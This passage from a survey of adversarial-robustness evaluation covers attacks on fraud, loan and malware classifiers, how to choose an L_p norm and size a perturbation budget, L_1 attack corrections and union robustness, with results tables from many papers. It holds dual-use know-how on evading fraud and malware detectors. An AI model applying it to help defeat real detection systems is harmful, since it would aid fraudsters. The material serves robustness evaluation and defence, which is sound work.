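Tabular data raise similar problems. A record can mix amounts of money with categories such as the type of card, and some fields depend on others. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that L_p limits preserve neither the categories nor the relationships between fields. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, automated systems or experts can often spot records that break these relationships.

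*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) measured how much this matters on three payment datasets and one loan dataset. Numerical fields were scaled by their standard deviations and categorical fields were one-hot encoded. The attacker could change every processed value by up to 0.1. That shifts an amount of money by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, but it can also turn "Visa" into 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, which doesn't correspond to any real card type.

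The loan records must also satisfy a formula that links the monthly instalment to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L x r x (1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t - 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attacker raises the loan to $10,500 without changing the instalment, the record is invalid because the instalment should be $348.75.

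Zeng and colleagues ran the attack in several ways. The first ignored the rules, and the second did the same but then discarded the invalid records. The third repaired the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment or choosing the card type with the largest value. The fourth also prevented changes to fields the attacker couldn't control, such as credit-bureau records.

They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the same as the fraud rate. Accuracy would be misleading, because a model that never flags anything is 99.83% accurate when 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. These are the results for a neural network without a defence:

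| Dataset | Fraud or default rate | No attack | Rules ignored | Repaired at each step | Repaired, some fields fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| LCLD (loans) | 20.0% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

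The Sparkov model's score fell from 0.626 to 0.440 when the attack repaired its records. Without repairs, the score seemed to fall to 0.005, which is no better than guessing, but none of those perturbed records passed the validity checks.

The drop from 0.683 to 0.598 on CCFD is hard to interpret for other reasons. The bank data was so heavily anonymised that there were no rules to check. Based on the published dataset size and fraud rate, each test set had only about 10 fraudulent payments. The score without an attack had a standard deviation of 0.189 across three runs. The attack changed how some payments were ranked but did not change any predictions.

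The loan data show the opposite danger. Zeng and colleagues counted the valid records on which the attack changed the model's prediction:

| Dataset | Rules ignored, then invalid records discarded | Repaired at each step | Repaired, some fields fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

These figures are averages over three runs. Anyone who ran the ordinary attack on the loan model and discarded the invalid results would find about 4 successes and might conclude that the model was safe. An attacker who followed the rules from the start would have over 2,800, about a tenth of the test set. Holding some fields constant removed most of the successes on IEEE-CIS but didn't reduce the number on the loan data, apparently because the loan model relied on fields that borrowers control.

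### A stress test without costs

Zeng and colleagues call their budget of 0.1 a "stress test" because it doesn't measure an attacker's effort or financial loss. If the incomes on loan applications have a standard deviation of $60,000, the budget lets a fraudster misstate income by up to $6,000, although a larger lie takes no more effort. Asking for a smaller loan leaves the fraudster with less money, but the budget counts a change of a tenth of a standard deviation the same in every field.

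The budget also rules out changes of category. Moving from Visa to Mastercard requires a change of 1 in two columns, so the repair always restores Visa after a perturbation of 0.1. A fraudster with two stolen cards could easily make that change. Zeng and colleagues suggest that future work set budgets in money or in the attacker's profit.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Even if an attack produces impossible records, training on them might help a model resist realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic attacks gave a botnet detector (which looks for traffic from hijacked computers) complete protection against the realistic attack, gave text classifiers partial protection, and gave malware detectors none. They link these differences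 to how far the two kinds of attack move inputs and whether they move them in similar directions.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, examined whether a model that resists unrealistic attacks also resists realistic ones. They tested five kinds of neural network on five datasets with an L_2 budget of 0.5. Their attack combines gradients with a genetic search and tries to satisfy each dataset's rules, such as the rule that a web address's hostname can't be longer than the whole address. They counted invalid records as failed attacks.

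For networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that followed them. After adversarial training with extra synthetic data, the two were related for three of the five kinds of network. An unrealistic test is therefore a poor way to choose between undefended models, and it isn't reliable for defended ones either.

Adversarial training itself often worked well against the attack that followed the rules:

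| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| Malware, TabTransformer | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

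It didn't always help. On the loan data, another kind of network, STG, fell from 66.4% to 15.6% clean accuracy after adversarial training.

All five networks were almost completely robust on the malware data, even without adversarial training, perhaps because the budget was too small. Many of the features record whether a Windows program uses a particular library or function. If these are stored as 0 or 1, switching one takes an L_2 perturbation of 1, which is twice the budget. The data came from Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found that malware was the case where training on unrealistic attacks didn't help. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that these detectors would withstand a real attacker.

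### When a feature-space test is enough

Feature-space tests are popular because they are quick to run. Pierazzi and colleagues searched for useful features in almost no time, but changing the code took up to 33 minutes for some apps, and all their experiments took about a month. If the model is a neural network, the evaluator can also use gradients, which is impossible when every step has to produce a working program.

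A feature-space test can also give a conservative estimate. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under limits that follow from the real constraints. If the limits include every feature list that the attacker can produce, then:

true robust accuracy within the limits ≤ true robust accuracy against real objects

This is the reverse of the inequality for the content filter. With the 20-feature limit for Android malware, neither inequality is guaranteed.

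The budget that Rajhans and Khawarey call "a realistic upper bound on adversarial capability" excludes some realistic changes. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so after rescaling, switching it takes a change of at least 2. Their largest budget was 0.3, which excludes a change such as a phisher removing an insecure form from a page.

Even with the right limits, doing well under PGD doesn't guarantee that a model is robust on real objects, because PGD may miss the worst case. For a linear model with binary features, such as DREBIN, the evaluator can calculate the worst case exactly under an L_0 budget. Switching a feature changes the malware score by a fixed amount, so the best attack switches the features that lower the score the most.

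An evaluator who can't build real objects for the whole test set can restrict the feature-space attack to features the attacker can control, repair dependent fields at every step, and then build real objects for a random sample of the inputs. The sample should include inputs on which the feature-space attack failed, unless the evaluator has shown that the attack's restrictions allow every realistic change.

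## Choosing the norm

The norm determines how the attacker may distribute a perturbation over the input. With an L_infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. With an L_1 budget of 12, they can change a dozen values from 0 to 1 but must then leave the rest unchanged. A model that resists one of these attackers can fail against the other.

### What each norm allows

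| Norm | What the attacker may do | What the perturbation usually looks like |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | change a limited number of values, each as far as the pixel range allows | a few isolated dots |
| L_1 | share a total amount of change among the values | strong specks on a small part of the image |
| L_2 | the same, but large changes use up the budget faster | a faint pattern, strongest where the model is most sensitive |
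| L_infinity | change every value by up to epsilon | faint noise over the whole image |

Evaluators need to state whether an L_0 budget counts pixels or values. Recolouring a single pixel changes three values, so the L_0 size of that change is 3 in values but 1 in pixels.

L_0 attacks are awkward to automate because L_0 only counts the changed values. Changing one of those values a little more leaves the count the same, so a search has no gradient to follow. Some attacks avoid gradients. The salt-and-pepper attack turns random pixels black or white until the model's label changes. The pointwise attack starts from an image the model misclassifies and restores the original values one at a time, as long as the model stays wrong. Gradient-based L_0 attacks exist too, such as sigma-zero from 2025, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites.

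An evaluator can also cover L_0 attacks with an L_1 budget. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that changes 12 values has an L_1 norm of at most 12. For this reason, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) chose to defend against L_1 attacks instead of L_0 attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

### The best first-order step

The differences in appearance follow from how an attacker gets the most out of each budget. For a small perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly:

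loss(x + delta) ≈ loss(x) + g_1 x delta_1 + ... + g_d x delta_d

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value increases. The attacker wants the largest possible sum of the products g_i x delta_i with an L_p norm of delta no greater than epsilon. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits this sum to the L_p norm of delta times the L_q norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can reach the limit by giving each change the same sign as its gradient entry and a size proportional to |g_i|^(q - 1). Therefore:

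largest rise in loss ≈ epsilon x (L_q norm of g)

L_q is called the dual norm of L_p. L_1 and L_infinity are duals of each other, and L_2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) derive this formula in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and report that its predictions closely match their experiments.

Take an input with three values, a gradient of (6, -3, 2) and a budget of 0.1:

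| Norm of the budget | Best step | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | (0.1, -0.1, 0.1) | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 1.1 |
| L_2 | (0.086, -0.043, 0.029) | √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 | 0.7 |
| L_1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |

L_infinity limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker does best by changing every value as much as allowed, even where the gradient is small. L_1 limits the total change across all values, so the attacker does best by changing only the value with the largest gradient. If that is the first of three values, a change of 0.01 there might raise the loss by 0.06, compared with only 0.02 on the third. L_2 is in between because doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the sum of squares, and the attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its gradient.

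PGD uses the L_infinity and L_2 steps directly, but the pure L_1 step changes only one value at a time, which makes the search very slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) therefore introduced SLIDE, an L_1 attack that changes many values in each step. It usually changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients, or about 31 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

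### Comparing the balls on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the L_infinity ball, where the perturbation has an L_2 norm of 55.4 x 8/255 = 1.74. That is more than three times the usual L_2 budget of 0.5. The largest L_infinity ball that fits inside that L_2 ball has a radius of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

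The L_2 ball doesn't fit inside the L_infinity ball either. An attacker with an L_2 budget of 0.5 can spend it all on one value and change it by 0.5, about 128 levels, where the L_infinity attacker is limited to 8. The table adds the L_1 budget of 12 that several papers use:

| Budget | Largest possible L_1 norm | Largest possible L_2 norm | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
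| L_2 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 127.5/255 |
| L_1 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 255/255 |

Each budget allows perturbations that the other two forbid, so robust accuracy under one does not bound robust accuracy under another. The balls do overlap, though. An L_2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change 254 values by 8/255 each, so both standard attackers can make any perturbation of that kind. All these figures change with the number of values in the image.

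### How the pixel range changes L_1 attacks

The L_1 attacker can't use a budget of 12 to change a single value by 12, because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The range also limits the other attackers, but much less, since their usual budgets are smaller. Croce and Hein (2021) found in *Mind the Box* that earlier L_1 attacks handled this limit badly, which made models look more robust than they were.

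With the range included, the best first-order step pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, until the budget runs out. Suppose the image is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the gradient is again (6, -3, 2), and the L_1 budget is 0.5. The first value can rise by only 0.1 and the second can fall by only 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for the third. The step is (0.1, -0.2, 0.2) and raises the loss by about 1.6. If an attacker instead spent the whole budget on the first value and then clipped it to the valid range, the step would be (0.1, 0, 0) and the loss would rise by 0.6. For random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than 2 x epsilon values on average, or more than 24 for a budget of 12.

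The projection after each step has a similar problem. For example, two pixels might have values of 0.9 and 0.5, with proposed changes of +0.6 and +0.4 and a budget of 0.5. Earlier attacks first projected onto the L_1 ball, which subtracts 0.25 from both changes and gives +0.35 and +0.15. They then clipped the first change to +0.1 because the pixel can't exceed 1, which left half the budget unused. The exact projection onto the valid part of the ball gives +0.1 and +0.4, which uses the whole budget, and it takes about as long to compute.

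Croce and Hein built an attack called L_1-APGD on these two corrections. It changes many values at first and fewer later, and it starts by searching balls with three times and then twice the budget. They combined two versions of it, which use different loss functions, with two other attacks to make an L_1 version of AutoAttack, and tested 12 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 12. Five of the models had published L_1 results, and robust accuracy was lower than published for all of them. Three fell by 3 to 7 points. The other two fell from 59.6% to 7.6% and from 81.2% to 15.1%, although Croce and Hein had to retrain the second because the original model wasn't available. Models with L_1 results from before 2021 therefore need retesting before anyone compares them with newer ones.

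### Capping the change to each value

Two papers from October 2026 combine the L_1 budget with a cap on how much each value can change. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used the cap as a measuring tool. They kept the total budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR-10, and lowered the cap from 255/255 (no cap) to 2/255. For each model, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success.

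L_1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes into specks, but on ordinary models they succeeded almost as often without doing so. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or lower met the 95% requirement. On one CIFAR-10 network, L_1-APGD succeeded on 96.0% of the images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255, which forces it to change at least 64 values to use its whole budget.

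On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the tightest cap that met the requirement for L_1-APGD was 32/255 for a model trained for L_1 and 64/255 for one trained for several norms. No cap in the experiment met it for a model trained for L_infinity, probably because that training had already made the model resistant to small changes, so the attack depended on large ones. The tightest usable cap also depends on the attack. On an L_infinity-trained ImageNet model, a cap of 4/255 did not lower SLIDE's success rate, but without a cap SLIDE succeeded on only 6.0% of the images, compared with 20.8% for L_1-APGD.

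An attack with a cap on individual changes has to respect the cap during the search. On one CIFAR-10 network, searching within the cap gave a success rate of 92.2%, while running an uncapped L_1-APGD attack and then clipping the large changes gave 46.7%. The uncapped attack can also be too weak. On one ImageNet model, adding a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate from 63.5% to 78.8%. Since a cap only removes options, the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples.

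Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, make the cap part of the threat model and design an attack for it. They allow an average change of 4/255 per value, which totals about 48 on CIFAR-10, four times the usual L_1 budget. Each pixel has its own random cap, typically around 12/255, so the attacker can change about a third of the values by their full cap. Their attack adds a reward for changing pixels where the original image had a large gradient. Across ten robust models, it raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 points over the best of three standard attacks under the same limits.

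This is useful evidence that standard attacks can distribute a limited budget poorly. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, who don't face random caps on their pixels. Shirian and Vadaei also report a separate comparison in which a version of L_1-APGD adapted to the setting was stronger than their attack. An evaluator who combines a total budget with a cap should run both kinds of attack.

### Why training for one norm may not help against another

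The dual-norm formula suggests why robustness to one norm may not carry over to another. For example, one model of CIFAR-10 images could have a gradient whose 3,072 entries are all 0.01, while a second model's gradient has one entry of 1 and the rest 0.

| Model | Rise in loss, L_infinity 8/255 | Rise in loss, L_1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies a little on every value | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Relies on one value | 0.03 | up to 1 |

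The model that depends on a single value resists small changes across the input but is vulnerable to one large change to that value. The other model has the opposite weakness.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some datasets, no classifier can be robust to both L_infinity and L_1 attacks. In their artificial dataset, each example has a label of +1 or -1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly towards the label. With 3,072 weak features and a shift of 0.036 each, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time. An L_infinity attacker with a budget of 0.072 can reverse every shift, which makes the weak features useless. An L_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, and that sum is typically about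 111 from the decision boundary. Averaged over these two attackers, no classifier can have an error rate below 50%, which is the rate for always answering +1.

The trade-off between norms is less extreme on real photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models with budgets of 4/255 for L_infinity attacks and 7.8 for L_1 attacks. The L_infinity model had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under L_infinity attacks, but it classified only 16.4% of images correctly under both types of attack. The L_1 model had a robust accuracy of 66.2% under L_1 attacks and 53.4% under L_infinity attacks. A model trained on whichever attack was worse for each image classified 61.1% correctly under both, about 5 points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without a trade-off.

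On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained for L_infinity learns to ignore pixel values below a threshold. As with the rounding defence, this leaves PGD without a useful gradient, so the model looks robust to L_1 and L_2 attacks. Attacks that use only the predicted label break it easily. Anyone testing a model outside the norm it was trained for should therefore include an attack that doesn't need gradients.

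### Robustness to several norms at once

Maini and colleagues used a method called multi steepest descent (MSD) to train models against L_infinity, L_2 and L_1 attacks at once. At each step of PGD, MSD computes the best step for each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

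| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L_infinity 0.03 | L_2 0.5 | L_1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L_2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L_1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

L_infinity training gave a good L_2 result but a poor L_1 result, and the union accuracy was only 15.6%. The training method failed in the L_1 row, where the model wasn't robust even to L_1 attacks. Croce and Hein later trained with their own attack and reached 60.3% accuracy at the same L_1 budget. They also measured 46.5% for the MSD model under L_1 attacks alone, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that.

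*Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which chooses among several specialised networks for each image, reports results on harder datasets. Its union accuracy is 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD. These gains are modest for about seven years of work, although the comparison depends on the budgets and networks used in the experiment.

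*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the public leaderboard and found that robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average under the worst norm than under L_infinity. Models trained for L_infinity were consistently weakest against L_1 attacks. An evaluator who has time for only one extra test of such a model should therefore choose L_1.

Union accuracy is only comparable between papers that use the same budgets. *S2O* (2026) claims the best CIFAR-10 result at two sets of budgets. The first set is L_infinity 2/255, L_2 0.5 and L_1 12. Its L_infinity ball fits entirely inside its L_2 ball, so the L_infinity attacker adds nothing, and the model faces two distinct attackers rather than the three listed. The second set, with L_infinity 8/255 and L_2 1.5, avoids this because the corners of the L_infinity ball are at an L_2 distance of 1.74 from its center, outside the L_2 ball.

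The definition of "union robustness" also varies. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of the L_infinity and L_2 results. For the L_infinity model of Maini and colleagues, that average would be 54.0%, but at most 50.7% of images can survive both attacks.

Even when computed correctly, union accuracy only covers attackers who use one norm at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half of the L_infinity allowance and half of the L_1 on the same image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L_infinity noise with a small rotation and shift lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

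### What people notice

One reason to choose a norm would be that it matches what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives counterexamples in both directions. Rotating an image slightly is almost invisible but can be a large perturbation in any L_p norm, because pixels along every edge change. Conversely, removing an important edge can change what people see with only a small L_p perturbation. Shirian and colleagues cite Sharif and others (2018) for the general point that closeness in an L_p norm doesn't mean that two images look alike.

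*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested pixel norms against the perception of human volunteers and found that none matched it. If a norm matched human vision, all the changes that people can only just notice would have about the same size in that norm. L_3, which attackers hardly ever use, came closest, but the sizes of these changes still varied considerably. Several more elaborate measures of image similarity also failed, including distances between the values inside a neural network.

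In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants compared an original image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. The participants' choices differed from a ranking by L_1 distance. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain this, because the choices were consistent across participants.

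This evidence undermines the claim that a norm measures how visible a change is, but bounding the norm can still keep the original label valid. The bound may exclude many harmless changes, such as rotations, as long as the changes it allows don't alter the class.

### Learned distances

Researchers have tried to replace L_p norms with distances that match human judgments of similarity more closely. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes both images through a trained neural network and compares their internal activations.

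An attacker can fool that network as well. *E-LPIPS* (2019) moved an image as far as possible towards a different one while keeping the LPIPS distance small, and the results looked clearly different from the original. It also found tiny changes that LPIPS rated as large. The paper's own version, also called E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random transformations of the images and was harder to fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found changes too small for people to see that reversed which of two images a metric rated as closer to a third.

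This is a serious problem for a perturbation budget, because an evasion attack searches the whole permitted set and may find images that no longer show the original class if the set includes them. LPIPS is safer for measuring the results of an attack that didn't optimize against it. Shirian and colleagues used it that way on ImageNet, where a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance of L_1-APGD's adversarial examples by about 68%. They don't claim that the changes are imperceptible.

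### Attacks outside the L_p norms

Another approach is to test changes that no L_p norm describes well. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted attacks that a developer wouldn't have trained against. Earlier ones were hard to reuse. Some worked only on particular kinds of image, such as faces with altered glasses, while others were slow or relied on image generators that could fail. Kang and colleagues offered five attacks that can follow a gradient on ordinary photographs:

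- Elastic bends the image by moving its pixels short distances.
- JPEG alters the compressed version of the image.
- Fog and Snow add artificial weather, with the attacker choosing the pattern.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped texture.

They added an L_1 attack as a sixth and ran each at six sizes. To score a model, they added up its accuracies at the six sizes, divided by the best accuracies that adversarial training against that same attack had achieved, and multiplied by 100. These are some of their results on 100 ImageNet classes, with training budgets on the 0 to 255 scale:

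| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L_infinity | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L_infinity 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L_infinity 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L_infinity 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L_2 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with a moderate L_infinity budget also helped against the other attacks. But raising the budget from 8 to 32 improved the L_infinity score and lowered the average score against the other attacks by about 10 points. Anyone who chose among the three L_infinity models in the table by L_infinity score alone would pick the one that does worst against attacks its developer hadn't foreseen.

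Defenders of L_p norms can reply that the alternatives are harder to compute and to agree on. Projecting onto an L_infinity ball takes one line of code, and two teams will get the same answer. With a learned distance, they must first agree on a network, and no simple formula gives the nearest permitted image. The attacks of Kang and colleagues each have their own units, with training budgets that included 8 for Snow, 1,600 for Gabor and 8,192 for Fog. These numbers mean little outside the software that produces the effects. To find comparable sizes, Kang and colleagues had to train many models against each attack and judge when the images began to confuse people. A different set of attacks or sizes could rank the models differently.

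L_p training also seems to transfer better than training against other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a model already trained for L_infinity. Further training against L_p attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or rotation, while training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce L_p robustness. This is a reason to keep L_infinity and L_2 as the common tests and to add a few non-L_p attacks that are not used in training and whose sizes are fixed in advance.

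## Setting the size of the perturbation budget

After choosing a norm, the evaluator has to decide how large a perturbation to allow, and this choice can greatly change the measured robustness. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports that a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 62% at an L_infinity budget of 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255.

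### Where the customary budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in their 2017 tests. RobustBench later adopted 8/255, along with 4/255 for ImageNet, from existing practice. The budgets are meant to leave the true label unchanged, but this aim doesn't explain the exact figures, because 6/255 might achieve it too.

Risse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has justified the usual budgets. The papers they cite also use 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 or 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Dividing by 255 makes sense because it makes the budget a whole number of brightness levels. The choice of 2, 4 or 8 levels looks more like a habit of picking powers of two than a result of measurement.

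Anyone who tests a new defence at 7/255 can't compare it directly with published results, so researchers keep using the old budgets. Even *Adversarial Frontiers*, which calls the choice of a single budget arbitrary, uses 8/255 and 4/255 as its reference points.

An evaluator could justify a budget in three ways:

- The change is hard to see.
- It is less than half the distance between classes.
- It costs the attacker no more than the attack is worth.

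### Half the distance between classes

If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each. When epsilon is at least D/2, an attacker can turn either original into that halfway image. The model can give the halfway image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two originals. If epsilon is below half the smallest distance between sampled images of different classes, a classifier can be robust on every sampled image by giving any input within epsilon of a sampled image that image's label.

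Risse and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the datasets below and measured how far each image is from the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest L_infinity distances. The budgets for Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs are those that some of the models they tested were trained for.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Budget in use | Budget as a share of half the distance |
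|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 8/255 | 23% |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 4/255 | 45% |

All four budgets pass the test. A budget of 8/255 would also pass on the traffic signs, but only barely, since it is about 90% of half the distance. A budget of 0.3 is plausible for MNIST but impossible for the signs. Risse and colleagues place the conflict at the full distance, where the attacker can turn one image into the other, but by the argument above it begins at half that distance.

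On CIFAR-10, the smallest distances in the other norms are 3.61 for L_2 and 130.77 for L_1. The usual L_2 budget of 0.5 is therefore about 28% of half the corresponding distance, and the L_1 budget of 12 is about 18%. By this measure, the three CIFAR-10 budgets are about equally conservative, although they allow very different perturbations.

These distances are limited evidence because they come from a sample, and adding images can lower the smallest distance but not raise it. A single mislabeled near-duplicate would also reduce the smallest distance to almost zero. Risse and colleagues removed duplicate and corrupted images before measuring.

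A more serious problem is that the attacker isn't limited to images in the dataset. If a faint stroke in a handwritten digit has a brightness of 0.3, the MNIST attacker can erase it completely, even though every image of a different digit in the dataset is at least 0.88 away. People have to look at the result to judge whether it still shows the original digit, as in the relabelling studies in the next section.

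Large L_infinity distances are also common. A distance of 0.88 means only that at least one pixel differs by 0.88. Two people's handwritten 7s will usually differ by that much in at least one pixel, because their strokes don't cover exactly the same pixels.

Finally, a robust classifier may exist even if no one can train it. CIFAR-10's smallest distance is three quarters of Fashion-MNIST's, so Risse and colleagues expected somewhat lower robustness on CIFAR-10. The drop they found was larger than they expected.

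### Different budgets for images of the same size

The dataset can matter even when the images have the same dimensions. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Three of their datasets have greyscale images of 28 x 28 pixels: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a rebuilt and extended MNIST). For adversarial training on all ten classes, they used these L_infinity budgets:

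| Dataset | Training budget |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 |
| KMNIST | 16/255 |
| QMNIST | 24/255 |

They list these settings without explaining them, but the budgets follow the same order as the distances between classes. The smallest distance between classes on MNIST, whose digits resemble those of QMNIST, is about 2.4 times that on Fashion-MNIST, and the training budget for QMNIST is 3 times that for Fashion-MNIST. The number of pixels can't account for the difference, although it matters when an evaluator applies a budget to images of a different size.

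Yadav and colleagues tested models on every dataset at the same series of budgets, from 0 to 55/255. Readers can therefore compare the datasets at equal budgets, as long as they remember that the defended models were trained for different ones.

### How visible a change of 8/255 is

Researchers often describe perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) recently tested this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, where they attacked models that answer questions about photographs. Their attack changes how confident the model appears while keeping its answer the same, so it isn't an evasion attack. But it uses PGD with an L_infinity limit of 8/255, and its perturbations reach that limit.

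They compared the original and altered photographs using LPIPS, the learned distance from the previous section, and SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. They also measured two harmless changes:

| Change to the photograph | Mean LPIPS (0 = identical) | Mean SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
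| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes a photograph about 11 times as much as the compression does and slightly less than the crop does. Measured by SSIM, the crop is a much larger change than the attack, probably because cropping moves every edge a little and SSIM compares patches at fixed positions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but "not strictly imperceptible", and say that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. LPIPS also varied widely around the average, with a maximum of 0.385 for a single image.

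The comparison with cropping is good evidence that the correct label usually stays the same, because a photograph cropped by two pixels still shows the same thing. It is weaker evidence that nobody would notice the attack, because a crop can pass for an ordinary photograph while noise on a clear sky may look suspicious. Both measures are also formulas rather than people's judgements.

Visibility can't justify the MNIST budget of 0.3, which allows obvious changes.

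### Whether software can detect the attack

A change that people miss may still be easy for a computer to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* therefore argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. The paper tests a simple detector that uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A perturbation that looks like random noise in the pixels can leave a clear trace in the strengths of these patterns. Logistic regression or a random forest then learns to separate attacked images from clean ones.

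The paper counts an attack as successful only if it fools the network and escapes the detector:

success under detection = attack success rate x share of attacked images that the detector misses

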